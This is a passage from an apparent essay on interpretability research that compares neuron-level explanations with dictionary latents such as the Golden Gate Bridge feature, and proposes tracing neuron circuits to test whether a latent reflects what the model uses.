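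*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the studied neurons' activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so these neurons affect predictions mainly through their strong activations. Automated research agents then described each neuron's function. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions alone reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neurons.

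Telling activating passages apart from random text is a fairly easy test. The description "famous bridges" would pass it even for a neuron that responded only to the Golden Gate Bridge, since random text seldom mentions any bridge. Recovering the damage from an ablation is a harder test, and is closer to the use criterion than anything Templeton and colleagues report for the bridge latent. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

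The best defense of dictionaries is that neurons and the bridge latent belong to different parts of a transformer. Goodfire's neurons are hidden units inside the layers, while the latent describes the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Even if every neuron in Sonnet had one clear function, the word "Bridge" would still be represented in the middle of the model as a sum of many neurons' outputs. A dictionary is a hypothesis about which directions in that sum the later layers use, and it could be correct even if superposition is less common among neurons than researchers once believed.

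Neurons and dictionary latents can also be used to test each other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as dictionary latents do, and used gradients to trace how the neurons work together. Someone with access to Sonnet could use this method to find which later neurons help produce "1937" when the model is asked when the Golden Gate Bridge opened. If those neurons respond mainly to the size of the activation along the latent's direction, the dictionary has found something that Sonnet uses to identify the bridge. If they depend just as much on several neighbouring directions, the representation is spread across those directions. If separate groups of neurons respond to San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing, and none responds to the latent's direction as a whole, the latent combines concepts that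 Sonnet represents separately.
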